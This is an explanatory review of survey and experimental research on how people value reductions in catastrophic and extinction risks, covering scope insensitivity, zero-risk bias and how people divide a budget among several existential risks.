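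If the chance is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85 percent per decade. At least five of every nine people would die, so each person's risk of dying is about 1 percent per decade. This is roughly ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident over the same period.

At $10 million per statistical life, lowering that 1 percent risk by a tenth would be worth about $10,000 to each American, or $3.4 trillion for the whole country. Finkel and Johnson's median of $316,000 per life would reduce this to about $320 per person, or still over $100 billion in total. So even someone who prefers the national question and its typical answer should support substantial spending if the risk is really 1 percent.

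The result is much more sensitive to the risk estimate. When asked for odds, people in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a median chance of 1 in 15 million that humanity will go extinct by 2100. If that risk is spread evenly over the decades, lowering it by a tenth would be worth only about $3 million to the entire country. The two estimates cover different events, since a disaster that kills five billion people need not end humanity, but that can't explain most of the gap. Shulman and Thornley use only the public's valuation of safety and take the probabilities from specialists.

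A big advantage of this approach is that nobody has to imagine eight billion deaths or judge whether $10 billion is a lot of money. Much of the evidence on ordinary safety also comes from real decisions about wages and products. Finkel and Johnson's questions can't replace this approach because the answers change far too much with the wording. Their approach would also be harder to apply to extinction, because they asked about 1,000 lives that a regulation would definitely save, while a measure against extinction would most likely save nobody and might save everyone. Research on catastrophe acceptance suggests that people wouldn't treat these as equivalent, even with equal expected deaths.

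But Finkel and Johnson are right that personal safety is only part of what people value. A calculation based on personal safety alone would give no weight to the survival of humanity as such, which many people seem to care about. Shulman and Thornley partly allow for this by having governments fund measures that mainly help future generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilization, up to the amount people now alive are willing to pay. Governments would have to ask people what that amount is.

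Shulman and Thornley also expect voters to accept their policy, because cost-benefit analysis is already a standard tool and the spending would benefit people alive today. But a program can be worth its cost on average and still lose a vote. A €21.80 tax for the European warning system probably would lose. Voters would also have to believe that the danger is as great as specialists say and that the program would reduce it.

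## Do people pay more for a larger cut in risk, and does reaching zero count extra?

Even voters who believe a program would reduce a danger may not care much about the size of the reduction. In surveys about ordinary health risks, people usually offer to pay more for a larger reduction, but far less than proportionally more, and many offer the same amount for both. Removing a risk completely seems to be an exception, since people often value that much more than an equally large reduction that leaves some of the risk.

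### How much payment rises

In 1999, James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed every contingent valuation study they could find since 1980 that asked people to value numerical reductions in health risks. Hammitt summarizes the results in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000). Only 14 of the 25 studies reported how willingness to pay varied with the size of the reduction. In 11 of those 14, people were willing to pay significantly more for larger reductions, which is weak scope sensitivity. The increase was not close to proportional in any of them, although under standard theory it should be for such small risks.

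By contrast, a 2011 review of 405 studies by Lindhjem and colleagues, cited by Herrera-Araujo and colleagues, found that fewer than 20 percent showed even weak sensitivity. But the two teams may have counted differently. A study that offers everyone the same reduction can't show any sensitivity. If Hammitt and Graham had counted the 11 studies without results as failures, their success rate would have fallen from 79 to 44 percent.

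British respondents in one study in their review said what they would pay for a safer bus on a trip abroad, where the risk of death was 8 in 100,000. On average, they offered £137 to lower the risk by 4 in 100,000 and £155 to lower it by 7 in 100,000. The median was £50 in both cases. Forty-two percent offered the same amount for both reductions, and 8 percent offered more for the smaller one.

The wording may have held the average down. In the Environmental Law Institute's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999), Alan Krupnick and colleagues point out that the researchers told respondents they had £200 to spend on the trip. A proportional increase would have taken the average to £240, which is more than that budget. But someone who offered £50 for the smaller reduction could easily have offered a proportional £88 for the larger one.

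Krupnick and colleagues also describe a survey about air bags in which Americans paid 23 percent more for a reduction twice as large. When the risks and the reductions were larger, they paid 6 percent more for a reduction 1.5 times as large. Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo cite a French survey on air pollution in which people paid 1.6 times as much for a reduction five times as large. The table puts these results on a common scale. If payment is assumed to be proportional to the reduction raised to some power, the last column shows that power, where 1 is a fully proportional response and 0 is no response.

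| Survey | Larger reduction ÷ smaller one | Payment for larger ÷ payment for smaller | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|
| British bus trip | 1.75 | 1.13 | 0.22 |
| American air bags, smaller reductions | 2 | 1.23 | 0.30 |
| American air bags, larger reductions | 1.5 | 1.06 | 0.14 |
| French air pollution | 5 | 1.6 | 0.29 |

With a power of 0.3, people would pay only twice as much for a reduction ten times as large.

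The pattern doesn't seem to depend on a particular culture. Hammitt, Liu and Lin (2000), in *Sensitivity of willingness to pay to the magnitude of risk reduction*, asked people in Taiwan and the United States about food poisoning, blood transfusions and pneumonia in old age. The results were similar in the two countries, with little evidence in either that willingness to pay was adequately sensitive to the size of the risk reduction. Beattie, Covey and colleagues (1998), in *On the contingent valuation of safety and the safety of contingent valuation*, found "extensive and persistent insensitivity" to the size of safety improvements, even though respondents discussed safety in focus groups before their interviews and had ample opportunity to revise their answers.

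### A one-in-a-billion chance of death

One experiment suggests that some people ignore probability almost completely when the outcome is death. *Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011) reports that in February 1998 the members of a French research center in quantitative economics received a hypothetical offer by email. They could choose and swallow one of a billion identical pills, exactly one of which was lethal, and if they survived they would get a million francs, which the paper converts to about $220,000. Of the 64 people who replied, 33 said they would refuse. When the researchers repeated the question in 2009, 77 of 120 people refused.

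If refusing means that the risk is worth more to a person than the money, each of them values their own life at more than

$$\frac{\$220{,}000}{1/1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \$220\text{ trillion}$$

That is several times the world's annual output. At $7 million per statistical life, avoiding a one-in-a-billion risk of death is worth less than a cent.

Hardly anyone lives as if their life were worth trillions. One respondent who switched from refusing to accepting explained that he took much bigger risks every day without such a high reward. Of the 57 people who answered in both years, only three switched that way, while 12 switched from accepting to refusing. Nine of the 15 who switched had had children in the meantime. Having children is a good reason to be more careful, but it doesn't justify demanding more than $220,000 for a risk this small.

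These respondents were not lay people. Eighty-four percent of the 1998 group had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics, so trouble with numbers is unlikely to explain the refusals. Chanel and Chichilnisky think people who refused focused on the frightening outcome and disregarded its probability. They propose replacing expected utility with a theory that gives extreme outcomes some weight no matter how unlikely.

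Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, apply this theory to the pill. A person gives a weight λ to the ordinary expected value of the gamble and the remaining 1 − λ to its worst outcome. Suppose she values her life at $3 million. Then as the number of pills grows without limit, the value of accepting approaches

$$\lambda \times \$3{,}000{,}000 + \$220{,}000$$

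If λ is below about 0.93, this is less than the $3 million she has by refusing, so she will refuse no matter how many pills there are. But the calculation assumes that refusing is safe, and a real person might die today even if she refuses. Death is then the worst outcome of both choices, so the extra weight on it cancels out and she should take the money.

Blasco and Chichilnisky also show that strong risk aversion could explain some refusals by people who value their lives at $7 million or less. But their utility function implies that such a person would also pay over $200,000 to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of death, which nobody does.

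A simpler explanation is that people hate to take on a new risk for money. For *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987) interviewed over 1,500 shoppers in Greensboro, North Carolina, about a fictitious insecticide or toilet bowl cleaner. Each product caused 15 injuries of each of two kinds per 10,000 bottles. The shoppers offered modest sums for a safer version. But when the interviewers asked what discount would make up for one more injury of each kind per 10,000 bottles, 62 to 77 percent said the product would be too risky to buy.

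The pill experiment is therefore good evidence that many people refuse a new deadly risk without weighing its size, but it reveals little about what they would pay to reduce a risk they already face. It offered only one price, so nobody knows whether the people who refused would have accepted a billion dollars. If the result carries over to extinction, the public would resist a new source of risk much more strongly than it would fund protection from an existing one.

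### Do people misunderstand the numbers?

Many people find small probabilities hard to compare. According to Krupnick and colleagues, 32 percent of respondents in an American survey by Hammitt and Graham didn't know that 5 in 100,000 is smaller than 1 in 10,000. If this confusion causes people's insensitivity to the size of a risk reduction, presenting the probabilities more clearly should lessen it.

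Corso and colleagues tested this by mailing pictures to Americans and then interviewing them by telephone about a side-impact air bag. For half of the respondents, the air bag lowered the annual risk of dying in a crash by 5 in 100,000. For the other half, it lowered the risk by 10 in 100,000. The researchers also randomly assigned people to different visual aids. Some received a ladder of risks on a linear or logarithmic scale, with comparisons such as the chance of dying in a fire. Others received a large sheet with 25,000 dots, and a control group received no aid. Hammitt's summary gives these median payments:

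| Visual aid | Reduction of 5 in 100,000 | Reduction of 10 in 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $232 | $256 | 1.10 |
| Linear scale | $279 | $383 | 1.37 |
| Logarithmic scale | $207 | $342 | 1.65 |
| Dots | $159 | $306 | 1.93 |

People who saw the dots paid almost twice as much for twice the protection. Corso and colleagues conclude that payments were consistent with proportionality among people who saw either the dots or the logarithmic scale. This is the best evidence that misunderstanding causes much of people's failure to pay in proportion to the cut in risk.

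This evidence is less conclusive than the ratios suggest. Each ratio compares two groups of only about 140 people. Given the standard errors, the true ratio for the dots could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.9, and the difference between the dots and no aid narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. People offered the larger reduction also started from a higher risk (25 instead of 20 in 100,000), so some may have been responding to the higher risk rather than the larger reduction. *Baseline Risk and Preference for Reductions in Risk-to-Life* (Horowitz and Carson, 1993) describes a case in which people preferred to reduce risks with a higher baseline, partly because of their views on how effectively the government could reduce each risk.

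The control group's figures also show why insensitivity matters for policy. Two measures that each lower the risk by 5 in 100,000 would seem to be worth $464 together, while one measure that lowers it by 10 in 100,000 would seem to be worth only $256. An agency could nearly double the apparent benefit of its work by splitting one measure into two. Hammitt raised this problem at the workshop in reply to the economist Richard Carson, who thought proportionality was "nice but not essential". Carson argued that some models of risk don't require it and that evidence from real markets is either missing or inconsistent with it. He agreed that it would be disturbing if people were unwilling to pay anything more for a larger reduction.

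Other attempts to explain the numbers have worked less well. Hammitt and Graham compared probabilities to minutes in a year (20 in 100,000 became 105 minutes), but this didn't make people more sensitive to the size of the reduction. In Hamilton, Ontario, a team including Krupnick and Maureen Cropper showed risks on a grid of 1,000 squares, had respondents fill in and erase squares, and tested their understanding. Alberini, Krupnick and colleagues (2001) report in *The Willingness To Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* that willingness to pay rose with the size of the reduction both there and in an American survey. But Cropper told the Environmental Law Institute workshop that it did not rise in proportion to the reduction in Hamilton, whichever statistical model the team used.

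People who are better at reasoning with probabilities give more consistent answers. Andersson and Svensson (2007), in *Cognitive Ability and Scale Bias in the Contingent Valuation Method*, gave 200 Swedish students a five-minute test and then asked what they would pay to lower their risk of dying in a bus accident by 4 and by 6 in 100,000. Seventy-seven percent of high scorers offered more for the larger reduction, compared with 59 percent of low scorers. Skill with probabilities, but not with plain arithmetic, predicted answers in proportion to the size of the reduction.

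High scorers may also have tried harder on both parts of the experiment. Andersson and Svensson used the number of course credits a student earned per semester as a rough measure of motivation, and found it was only weakly related to sensitivity. Motivation is also a less likely explanation because the result was stronger for probability questions, whereas a motivated student should do better on every kind of question. Still, almost a quarter of the high scorers did not offer more for the larger reduction, even though they valued both reductions one after the other and had a picture of 10,000 squares to help them.

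Most of the inconsistency in this study does not show in the average. As a group, the students paid about 50 percent more for the larger reduction, as theory predicts. But 36.5 percent of them did not offer more for it, and only about 10 percent gave the pattern that theory requires, with payment rising slightly less than proportionally. Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo found something similar among 1,000 French adults. Their sample as a whole passed every test of consistency, but only 42 percent of responses belonged to a group that passed them all, so an average that looks rational is a poor guide to how people would vote.

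Herrera-Araujo and colleagues propose avoiding tiny probabilities by asking people about risk reductions of whole percentage points, then using a formula to correct for people's limited money and the dead-anyway effect. The formula recovered the right values from simulated survey answers, which shows that the correction works if people answer consistently. The simulation did not test whether real people answer that way.

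They also cite evidence that people make better choices when they see how a risk adds up over time. An annual risk of 1 in 100,000 is about 1 in 1,000 over a century. Surveys about extinction often present the risk this way already, by asking about the next 100 years.

### Disbelief and expressions of concern

Respondents may understand the numbers perfectly well and not believe them. The economist Kip Viscusi suggested that people combine the stated reduction with their own expectations about how well a measure works. Suppose a woman expects an air bag to lower her risk by 10 in 100,000, and gives her own estimate four times as much weight as the researchers' figure. If they say the reduction is 5 in 100,000, she will believe it is 9:

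$$0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 10 = 9$$

If the researchers say 10, she will believe 10. She should then pay only about 11 percent more for the reduction they call twice as large, which is almost exactly what the group without a visual aid did. Her answers are consistent with the numbers she believes, which the researchers don't observe.

Researchers can test this by asking people how large a reduction they expect and checking whether their payments are proportional to it. Hammitt notes that researchers can't work out how people trade money for safety unless they know these beliefs. The air bag experiment provides only indirect evidence. Everyone heard about the same product, so disbelief can't explain why the dots made people more sensitive unless the dots also made the figures more convincing.

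People may also offer money to express concern. Those who offer $50 for any measure that improves safety may be showing that they care about safety rather than valuing a particular reduction in risk. Economists first worried about this when respondents offered about the same amount to protect very different numbers of wild animals or areas of wilderness. If people only wanted to express support, showing them the risk more clearly should not change their offers, because there would be no misunderstanding to correct. The results with the dots therefore count against this explanation for air bags.

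But people buy air bags for themselves, which gives them little opportunity to express concern for the world. Preventing extinction is more like saving a wilderness. Expressing concern could easily be a major part of what people do in surveys about extinction, even if it is a minor part in surveys about air bags. It might also be partly why people neglect the number of deaths in a disaster.

Another possible explanation is that people have a threshold for what counts as safe. Someone who considers an annual risk of 27 in 10,000 safe and 28 in 10,000 dangerous would pay for a small reduction that crosses that line, but nothing extra for a larger one. Hammitt thinks this explanation is ad hoc, since thresholds could just as easily make people ignore a small reduction and pay a lot for one twice as large. In all the studies he reviewed, people paid too little extra for the larger reduction,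 so thresholds probably aren't the main cause.

### The pull of zero

The best-known argument that reaching zero risk counts extra uses Russian roulette, where most people feel that removing the only bullet is worth more than removing one of four. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used this example in 1979 to support prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. They appealed to the reader's intuition and reported no survey.

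In prospect theory, people don't multiply the value of an outcome by its probability but by a decision weight, which is too high for small probabilities and zero for impossible events. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman gave a formula for this weight. For losses it is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{0.69}}{\left(p^{0.69} + (1-p)^{0.69}\right)^{1/0.69}}$$

A 10 percent chance of a loss gets a weight of 0.170, and a 5 percent chance gets 0.111. Going from 10 to 5 percent therefore removes a weight of 0.059, while going from 5 percent to zero removes 0.111, nearly twice as much. The formula also fits the Russian roulette case, where removing the only bullet takes away a weight of 0.231 and removing one of four takes away 0.110. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the exponent from 25 graduate students' choices between gambles for money, so these figures are only a rough guide to how the public thinks about death.

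The formula gives no special bonus for reaching zero, but each percentage point counts for more as the risk gets smaller. Lowering a risk from 5 percent to 0.1 percent removes about 92 percent of the weight that eliminating it would. If people follow this curve, they will value a measure that nearly eliminates a danger almost as much as one that eliminates it completely, but they may value it much less if they care about reaching zero for its own sake. This difference matters for extinction because hardly any measure could bring the risk to zero.

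We can tell the two apart using data from Viscusi and colleagues, who asked shoppers what they would pay to lower both kinds of injury from 15 per 10,000 bottles to 10, to 5 and to zero. The table shows the answers of people without young children who considered the insecticide, which normally cost $10 a bottle. The last column applies the 1992 formula to the same risks.

| Reduction in both injuries, per 10,000 bottles | Average payment for this step | Share of total payment | Share according to the formula |
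|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 10 | $1.04 | 27% | 24% |
| 10 to 5 | $0.34 | 9% | 29% |
| 5 to 0 | $2.41 | 64% | 47% |

Under the formula, the value rises with every step. Actual payments fell and then jumped, so these shoppers seem to have valued reaching zero even more than the formula implies. They were also quite insensitive to the size of the reduction when neither option reached zero. They paid 32 percent more to prevent 10 injuries of each kind than to prevent 5, but nearly three times as much to prevent all 15 as to prevent 10.

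Parents considering the insecticide and people without young children considering the toilet bowl cleaner also valued the last step most. Parents considering the toilet bowl cleaner valued the first and last steps equally, at $0.99 each. In each of the four groups, 59 to 75 percent of people valued the last step more than the one before it, and at most 11 percent valued it less. The questions about complete removal seem to have come first, which may have made the partial reductions look disappointing.

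The study also contains evidence of zero-risk bias that Viscusi and colleagues don't discuss. People without young children would pay an average of $2.05 to eliminate the 15 inhalation poisonings and $1.85 to eliminate the 15 skin poisonings, each with the other risk unchanged. But they would pay only $1.37 to prevent 10 of each, or 20 in all.

People must have been paying extra to see one of the numbers reach zero, because thinking one injury worse than the other can't explain both results. Let *a* be the value of preventing an inhalation poisoning and *b* the value of preventing a skin poisoning. The first comparison implies that 15*a* is greater than 10*a* + 10*b*, so *a* must be more than twice *b*. The second implies that *b* is more than twice *a*, which contradicts the first. Two of the other three groups show the same contradiction.

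The shoppers would not pay a further premium for eliminating both risks. They offered $3.78 for a completely safe insecticide, slightly less than the combined $3.90 they offered for eliminating each risk separately. They apparently valued eliminating an individual risk rather than feeling completely safe. If so, a measure that eliminates one cause of extinction might win the extra support even if other causes remain.

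Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, mailed questionnaires to American legislators, judges, oil and chemical executives, economists, environmentalists and specialists in hazardous waste. Like shoppers, the respondents showed zero-risk bias. They tended to favor cleaning up some sites completely, and the groups gave similar answers.

These respondents are the kind of people who make policy, but they don't represent the public, or even their own professions. Only 9 percent of the legislators replied, for example. Baron and colleagues caution that one can't tell from a mailed questionnaire why people answered as they did, and that any conclusion about bias needs support from laboratory studies.

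### When it is reasonable to pay more for zero

Paying extra for zero can be reasonable. Viscusi and colleagues note that eliminating a risk also removes the anxiety about it and the need to think about it. A parent with a harmless cleaner under the sink doesn't need to lock the cupboard. A risk that remains also needs monitoring, which costs money every year. People can keep arguing about whether a safety device has lowered a risk to 5 percent or 8 percent, but that argument ends if the government bans the dangerous product and it disappears.

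They also give two explanations that are harder to defend. One is the decision weights of prospect theory, and the other is that people overestimate small risks but not a risk of zero. For example, if shoppers treat 5 injuries in 10,000 as 20 and 10 injuries as 23, they will think that going from 5 to zero prevents 20 injuries and going from 10 to 5 prevents only 3.

If the danger of extinction recurs, people have a further reason to value the last step more. If humanity faces the same chance *p* of extinction every century, it will survive for an average of 1/*p* centuries. Permanently lowering the chance from 10 to 5 percent raises the average from 10 centuries to 20. Lowering the chance from 5 to 1 percent raises the average to 100 centuries, and removing the risk leaves the average without limit. A person who wants humanity to last as long as possible should therefore pay more for each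 further percentage point of reduction.

This argument is weaker when there are other dangers. If humanity also faces a separate 5 percent risk each century that nobody can reduce, cutting the first risk from 10 to 5 percent adds about three centuries, and cutting it from 5 percent to zero adds ten. The second cut is still worth more, but its value is no longer unlimited. The argument doesn't apply to a danger humanity faces only once, because each percentage point removed then adds the same amount to the chance of survival.

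Most of these reasons also depend on people believing that the risk will fall to zero. A manufacturer can stop an ingredient in a cleaner from poisoning people by removing it. But nobody could show that a telescope or a treaty had reduced a risk of extinction to zero. The government would still have to monitor the danger, and experts would still disagree about the numbers. People who say in a survey that they would pay extra for zero risk might not pay it for a real program if they doubt that it would eliminate the risk.

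### From household products to extinction

Nearly all of this evidence concerns private health risks, such as car crashes, food poisoning and household chemicals. No one seems to have published a survey comparing what separate groups would pay for different reductions in the chance of extinction. Applying the health results to extinction assumes that people react to a danger to everyone as they do to a danger to themselves. But when a danger is shared, people can also free ride or pay out of concern for others.

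It also assumes that they would have similar trouble with the numbers. They might have less, because surveys about extinction often use whole percentages. But the 25,000 dots that worked best for air bags may not work for extinction. With air bags, each dot can stand for a driver, and people can easily imagine being one of them. With extinction, the dots would have to stand for 25,000 possible futures of the same humanity, including some in which everybody dies.

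Disbelief in the stated risks is likely to be a bigger problem for extinction than for air bags. The risk of dying in a crash can be estimated by counting past deaths, but there are no past human extinctions to count, and specialists' estimates differ widely. People who distrust all these estimates might offer the same amount for a cut from 10 to 9 percent as for a cut from 10 to 5 percent, even if they would pay more for a larger cut they believed in.

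## Can people divide a budget well among several extinction risks?

A government that wants to prevent extinction has to decide how much to spend and how to divide the money among several dangers. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, ran two experiments that asked Americans to divide such a budget, and analyzed the answers of 2,072 people. Participants correctly put more money into the risks that money would reduce the most. But they spread the money too evenly, and gave too little weight to how likely humanity already was to survive each risk.

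### Why the chances of survival multiply

Humanity has to survive every extinction risk, because any one of them could end it. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the chances of surviving each one.

Elga and colleagues give an example in which humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 percent chance of surviving another, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6 percent. Raising the 4 percent to 9 percent would bring the overall chance to 3.6 percent, while raising the 40 percent to 80 percent would bring it to only 3.2 percent. The 5-point improvement does more good than the 40-point one because humanity would probably still die in the deadlier catastrophe if nobody reduced that risk.

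Surviving an asteroid does humanity little good if a pandemic then kills everyone. With ordinary dangers, the benefits are separate. Someone who divides money between malaria and measles can add up the lives saved, because one person's death from measles doesn't cancel the benefit of saving another from malaria.

### The best way to divide the money

In the experiments, the chance of surviving a risk rises in proportion to the money spent on it. Let *s* be the chance of surviving a risk if nobody spends anything on it, which the researchers call baseline survival. Let *a* be its addressability, meaning how much the chance would rise if the whole budget went to that risk, and let *v* be the fraction of the budget it actually gets. The overall chance of survival is then

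$$S = (s_1 + a_1 v_1)(s_2 + a_2 v_2)\cdots(s_n + a_n v_n)$$

Spending a little more on one risk raises *S* by the same percentage as it raises the chance of surviving that risk. The next dollar should therefore go to the risk with the lowest ratio of survival to addressability, (*s* + *av*)/*a*. That ratio equals *s*/*a* + *v*, so it rises as the risk gets more money. The best plan is to fund the risk with the lowest ratio until its ratio matches the next lowest, and then to split further spending equally between the two. Elga and colleagues prove that this rule gives the only best allocation when the budget is too small to eliminate any of the risks.

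Suppose risk 1 has a baseline survival of 0.50 and an addressability of 0.40, while risk 2 has 0.60 and 0.35. The ratios of baseline survival to addressability are 1.25 and about 1.71. The first 46 percent of the budget should go to risk 1, which closes the gap, and the remaining 54 percent should be split equally. Risk 1 therefore gets about 73 percent of the budget and risk 2 about 27 percent.

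| Spent on risk 1 | Spent on risk 2 | Chance of surviving risk 1 | Chance of surviving risk 2 | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 100% | Nothing | 90% | 60% | 54.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 77.5% | 54.25% |
| 73% | 27% | 79.3% | 69.4% | 55.0% |

The even split is far from the best one, but its chance of survival is less than one percentage point lower. Elga and colleagues mostly measure how far people's allocations were from the best ones, so their results don't directly show how much chance of survival people gave up.

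### How participants divided $100 million

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,199 Americans online and kept the 783 who passed a check question. Participants imagined that they ran an organization with $100 million to spend on reducing existential risk. Each saw 6 of 120 problems. Every problem described three abstract disasters and gave the probability of each and how much the full budget would lower it. Participants had to minimize the chance that any of the three would happen and explain their reasoning in writing.

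The researchers generated the numbers at random, so the risks were often enormous. The example problem in a forum post by Elga had three disasters, with probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 percent. Humanity's chance of surviving all three was less than 1 in 1,000.

To measure how evenly people spread the money, the researchers used entropy, which is 0 if one risk gets everything and about 1.10 if all three get the same amount. The best allocations had an average entropy of 0.83, which is the entropy of a split of $68 million, $22 million and $10 million. Participants' allocations averaged 1.03, which is the entropy of a split of $50 million, $30 million and $20 million.

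This probably overstates how evenly individual people spread their money. The statistical test used one value per problem, apparently the entropy of the average allocation, and about 39 people answered each problem. If everyone had put all their money on one risk, with a third of people choosing each risk, the average would still have been perfectly even.

The evidence that people neglected baseline survival is stronger. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula in which each risk has a score:

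$$w_i = 2.39 \times \frac{a_i}{\text{sum of all } a} - 0.97 \times \frac{s_i}{\text{sum of all } s}$$

A risk's share of the money is $e^{w_i}$ divided by the sum of $e^{w}$ over all three risks. When the researchers fitted the same formula to the best allocations, the weights were 2.98 for addressability and 3.63 for baseline survival. Participants gave addressability about 80 percent of its weight in the best allocations, but gave baseline survival only 27 percent. Careless answers and averaging should shrink both weights, so they can't easily explain why one shrank so much more than the other.

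Neglecting baseline survival can substantially reduce the benefit of a budget. If three risks are equally addressable, at 0.20, and have baseline survival of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.70, spending everything on the deadliest would raise overall survival from 2.8 to 8.4 percent. The fitted formula predicts that people would spend only about 42 percent of the money on that risk. Their allocation would raise overall survival to 6.4 percent and achieve about two thirds of the possible gain.

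The results do not seem to come from participants misunderstanding the goal and trying to maximize the sum of the survival chances instead of the product. If they had done so, they should have put all their money on the most addressable risk, but the researchers found that they did not.

### Why clearer wording did not help

The ratio of survival to addressability takes some effort to calculate, so a second experiment presented the same 120 problems in two other ways. One version described the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. The other also gave a multiplying factor, which is how many times higher the chance of avoiding a disaster would be if the whole budget went to preventing it. For the two risks in the table of splits above, the factors would be 1.8 and about 1.6. A higher factor always means a lower ratio of survival to addressability, so participants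 could see which risk should get the most money without calculating anything.

| Version | Weight on addressability | Weight on baseline survival | Failed the check question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 2.39 | 0.97 | 34.7% |
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 2.94 | 0.34 | 33.6% |
| Chance of avoiding disaster, with factor | 3.31 | 0.40 | 59.1% |
| Best allocations | 2.98 | 3.63 | |

The new versions seem to have made people's choices worse, although Elga and colleagues conclude that the wording made little difference. The correlation between participants' average allocations and the best ones fell from 0.74 to 0.52 in both, and the weight on baseline survival fell by more than half. One of the tests they rely on could not have shown a difference, because it compares the average share of money per risk, which is always one third when three shares add up to 100 percent. A regression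 that allowed for this also showed no significant effect.

People may find a 98 percent chance of disaster alarming and spend more on it, but see a 2 percent chance of avoiding it as hopeless. The new wording also described spending as increasing the chance of survival, which may have drawn attention to the size of the increase and away from the starting probability.

The high failure rate on the check question suggests that many people found the multiplying factor confusing. It also means that the people left in that group, 492 out of 1,203, had passed a harder test than the others. If inattention caused the poor allocations, this group should have allocated better than the others, but it didn't.

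### Do people neglect the deadliest risk or favor it?

Other experiments on chances that multiply found the opposite mistake. In *The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022), people could win a bonus only if two independent requirements were both met. One requirement was less likely to be met than the other, and people could raise the chance of one of them by repeatedly typing "ab" on a keyboard.

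For example, suppose the requirements have 20 and 40 percent chances of being met. Raising the 20 percent to 35 percent or the 40 percent to 70 percent gives the same overall chance of winning, 14 percent. In a study that matched improvements this way, people chose to do the typing in 59 percent of decisions about the less likely requirement and 49 percent of decisions about the more likely one. People still favored the less likely requirement when improving the other would have helped them more. Showing them the overall chance of winning reduced the bias but did not remove it.

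Lewis and colleagues think people see the less likely requirement as the main obstacle and judge every improvement by its effect on that obstacle. They also gave 67 managers a story about a self-driving car that needed two new technologies. Eighty-seven percent chose to help the one less likely to be ready, although helping the other would have done as much good.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Elga and colleagues. If a budget could produce either of the improvements in the 20 and 40 percent example, splitting it evenly would be best. Elga and colleagues' formula predicts that people would give only about 38 percent to the less likely requirement, though it's a rough guide here because they fitted it to problems with three risks.

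Attention may explain part of the difference. Lewis and colleagues excluded many participants for failing checks or rushing, and those people tended to show no bias or the opposite one, apparently because they looked only for the biggest increase. Elga and colleagues' participants behaved somewhat like those excluded people. But the group that saw the multiplying factor gave baseline survival very little weight even though it had passed a demanding check. The experiments also differed in that Lewis and colleagues paid real bonuses and had participants improve one requirement at a time instead of dividing money. Nobody seems to have tested which of these differences matters.

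The two biases would lead governments to make different mistakes. Lewis and colleagues warn that policymakers may spend too little on threats that seem less severe but are easier to reduce. The allocations in Elga and colleagues' experiments suggest that policymakers would spend a little on every threat.

Earlier experiments may help explain why people gave so little weight to low survival. Lewis and Simmons (2019), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, found that people worked harder to improve good odds than poor ones, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. In one laboratory study, 158 people could type to improve their chances of winning small prizes. For a $5 gift card, typing would raise the chance either from 3 to 15 percent or from 85 to 97 percent. Across all the prizes, the odds that people would agree to type were about 3.5 times as high when their chances were already good.

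The pattern was weaker but still present when people imagined trying to prevent something bad. In one scenario, a painful treatment lowered a patient's risk of death either from 96 to 91 percent or from 9 to 4 percent. Across four such scenarios, the odds that people would act were about 1.6 times as high when the initial risk was low. The dead-anyway effect would instead make people more likely to act when the initial risk was high.

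Lewis and Simmons argue that people imagine how they will feel afterward, and that a cost feels wasted if it ends in failure. In another of their studies, participants rated buying extra raffle tickets 4.6 out of 7 if they imagined winning and 3.2 if they imagined losing, even though the extra tickets didn't affect the result in either case. Decision weights like those in prospect theory can't explain much of the pattern. When people separately priced a prize draw at each probability, the gap between high and low chances was about a seventh as large and no longer statistically significant.

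Someone who considers each disaster separately might therefore feel that money spent on a 98 percent risk is probably wasted. This is only a guess, because Elga and colleagues didn't ask how people expected to feel. It doesn't contradict the worst-first results, since those participants had the same overall chance of winning whichever requirement they improved. The bias could even increase real-world support for preventing extinction, because most people think humanity will probably survive the century and so can expect to feel that the money was well spent.

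### Does seeing the options side by side explain it?

People who priced a single air bag offered only a little more for twice the protection, unless they had a good visual aid. Elga and colleagues' participants were much more sensitive to the size of the risk reduction. The researchers' formula implies that if three risks have the same baseline survival and one is twice as addressable as each of the others, it will get about 1.8 times as much money as each other risk.

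A natural explanation is that they saw the reductions together. A reduction of 5 in 100,000 means little to most people by itself, but anyone can see that 10 is more than 5. Psychologists call judging options side by side "joint evaluation" and judging each one alone "separate evaluation." According to the literature summarized in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, the features that people can judge only by comparison are almost always numbers. Joint evaluation also takes longer and makes people rely less on feelings.

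In *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, Habib, Hardisty and colleagues (2024) studied how 300 people in Britain would donate to two charities. Each charity wanted to raise £3,000, but one had raised £2,930 and the other only £300. People who saw both charities decided how to divide a £100 lottery prize between them if they won it. On average, they gave £65 to the charity farther from its goal and £35 to the other. People who saw only one charity gave an average of £56 if it was far from its goal and £51 if it was close. The researchers conclude that comparing the charities made it easier to see which needed more help.

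*Choice Bracketing revisited* reports a replication of a classic experiment in which people evaluate two candidates. Among people who saw only one candidate, one of the two received ratings about half a standard deviation higher than the other. Among people who saw both, the difference nearly disappeared, but the preference did not reverse.

Neither study involved the size of a risk reduction, and letting people compare sizes doesn't ensure that they will offer more for a larger reduction. In the British bus survey and the Swedish student survey, both about ordinary safety, people priced a smaller and a larger reduction, and many offered no more for the larger one.

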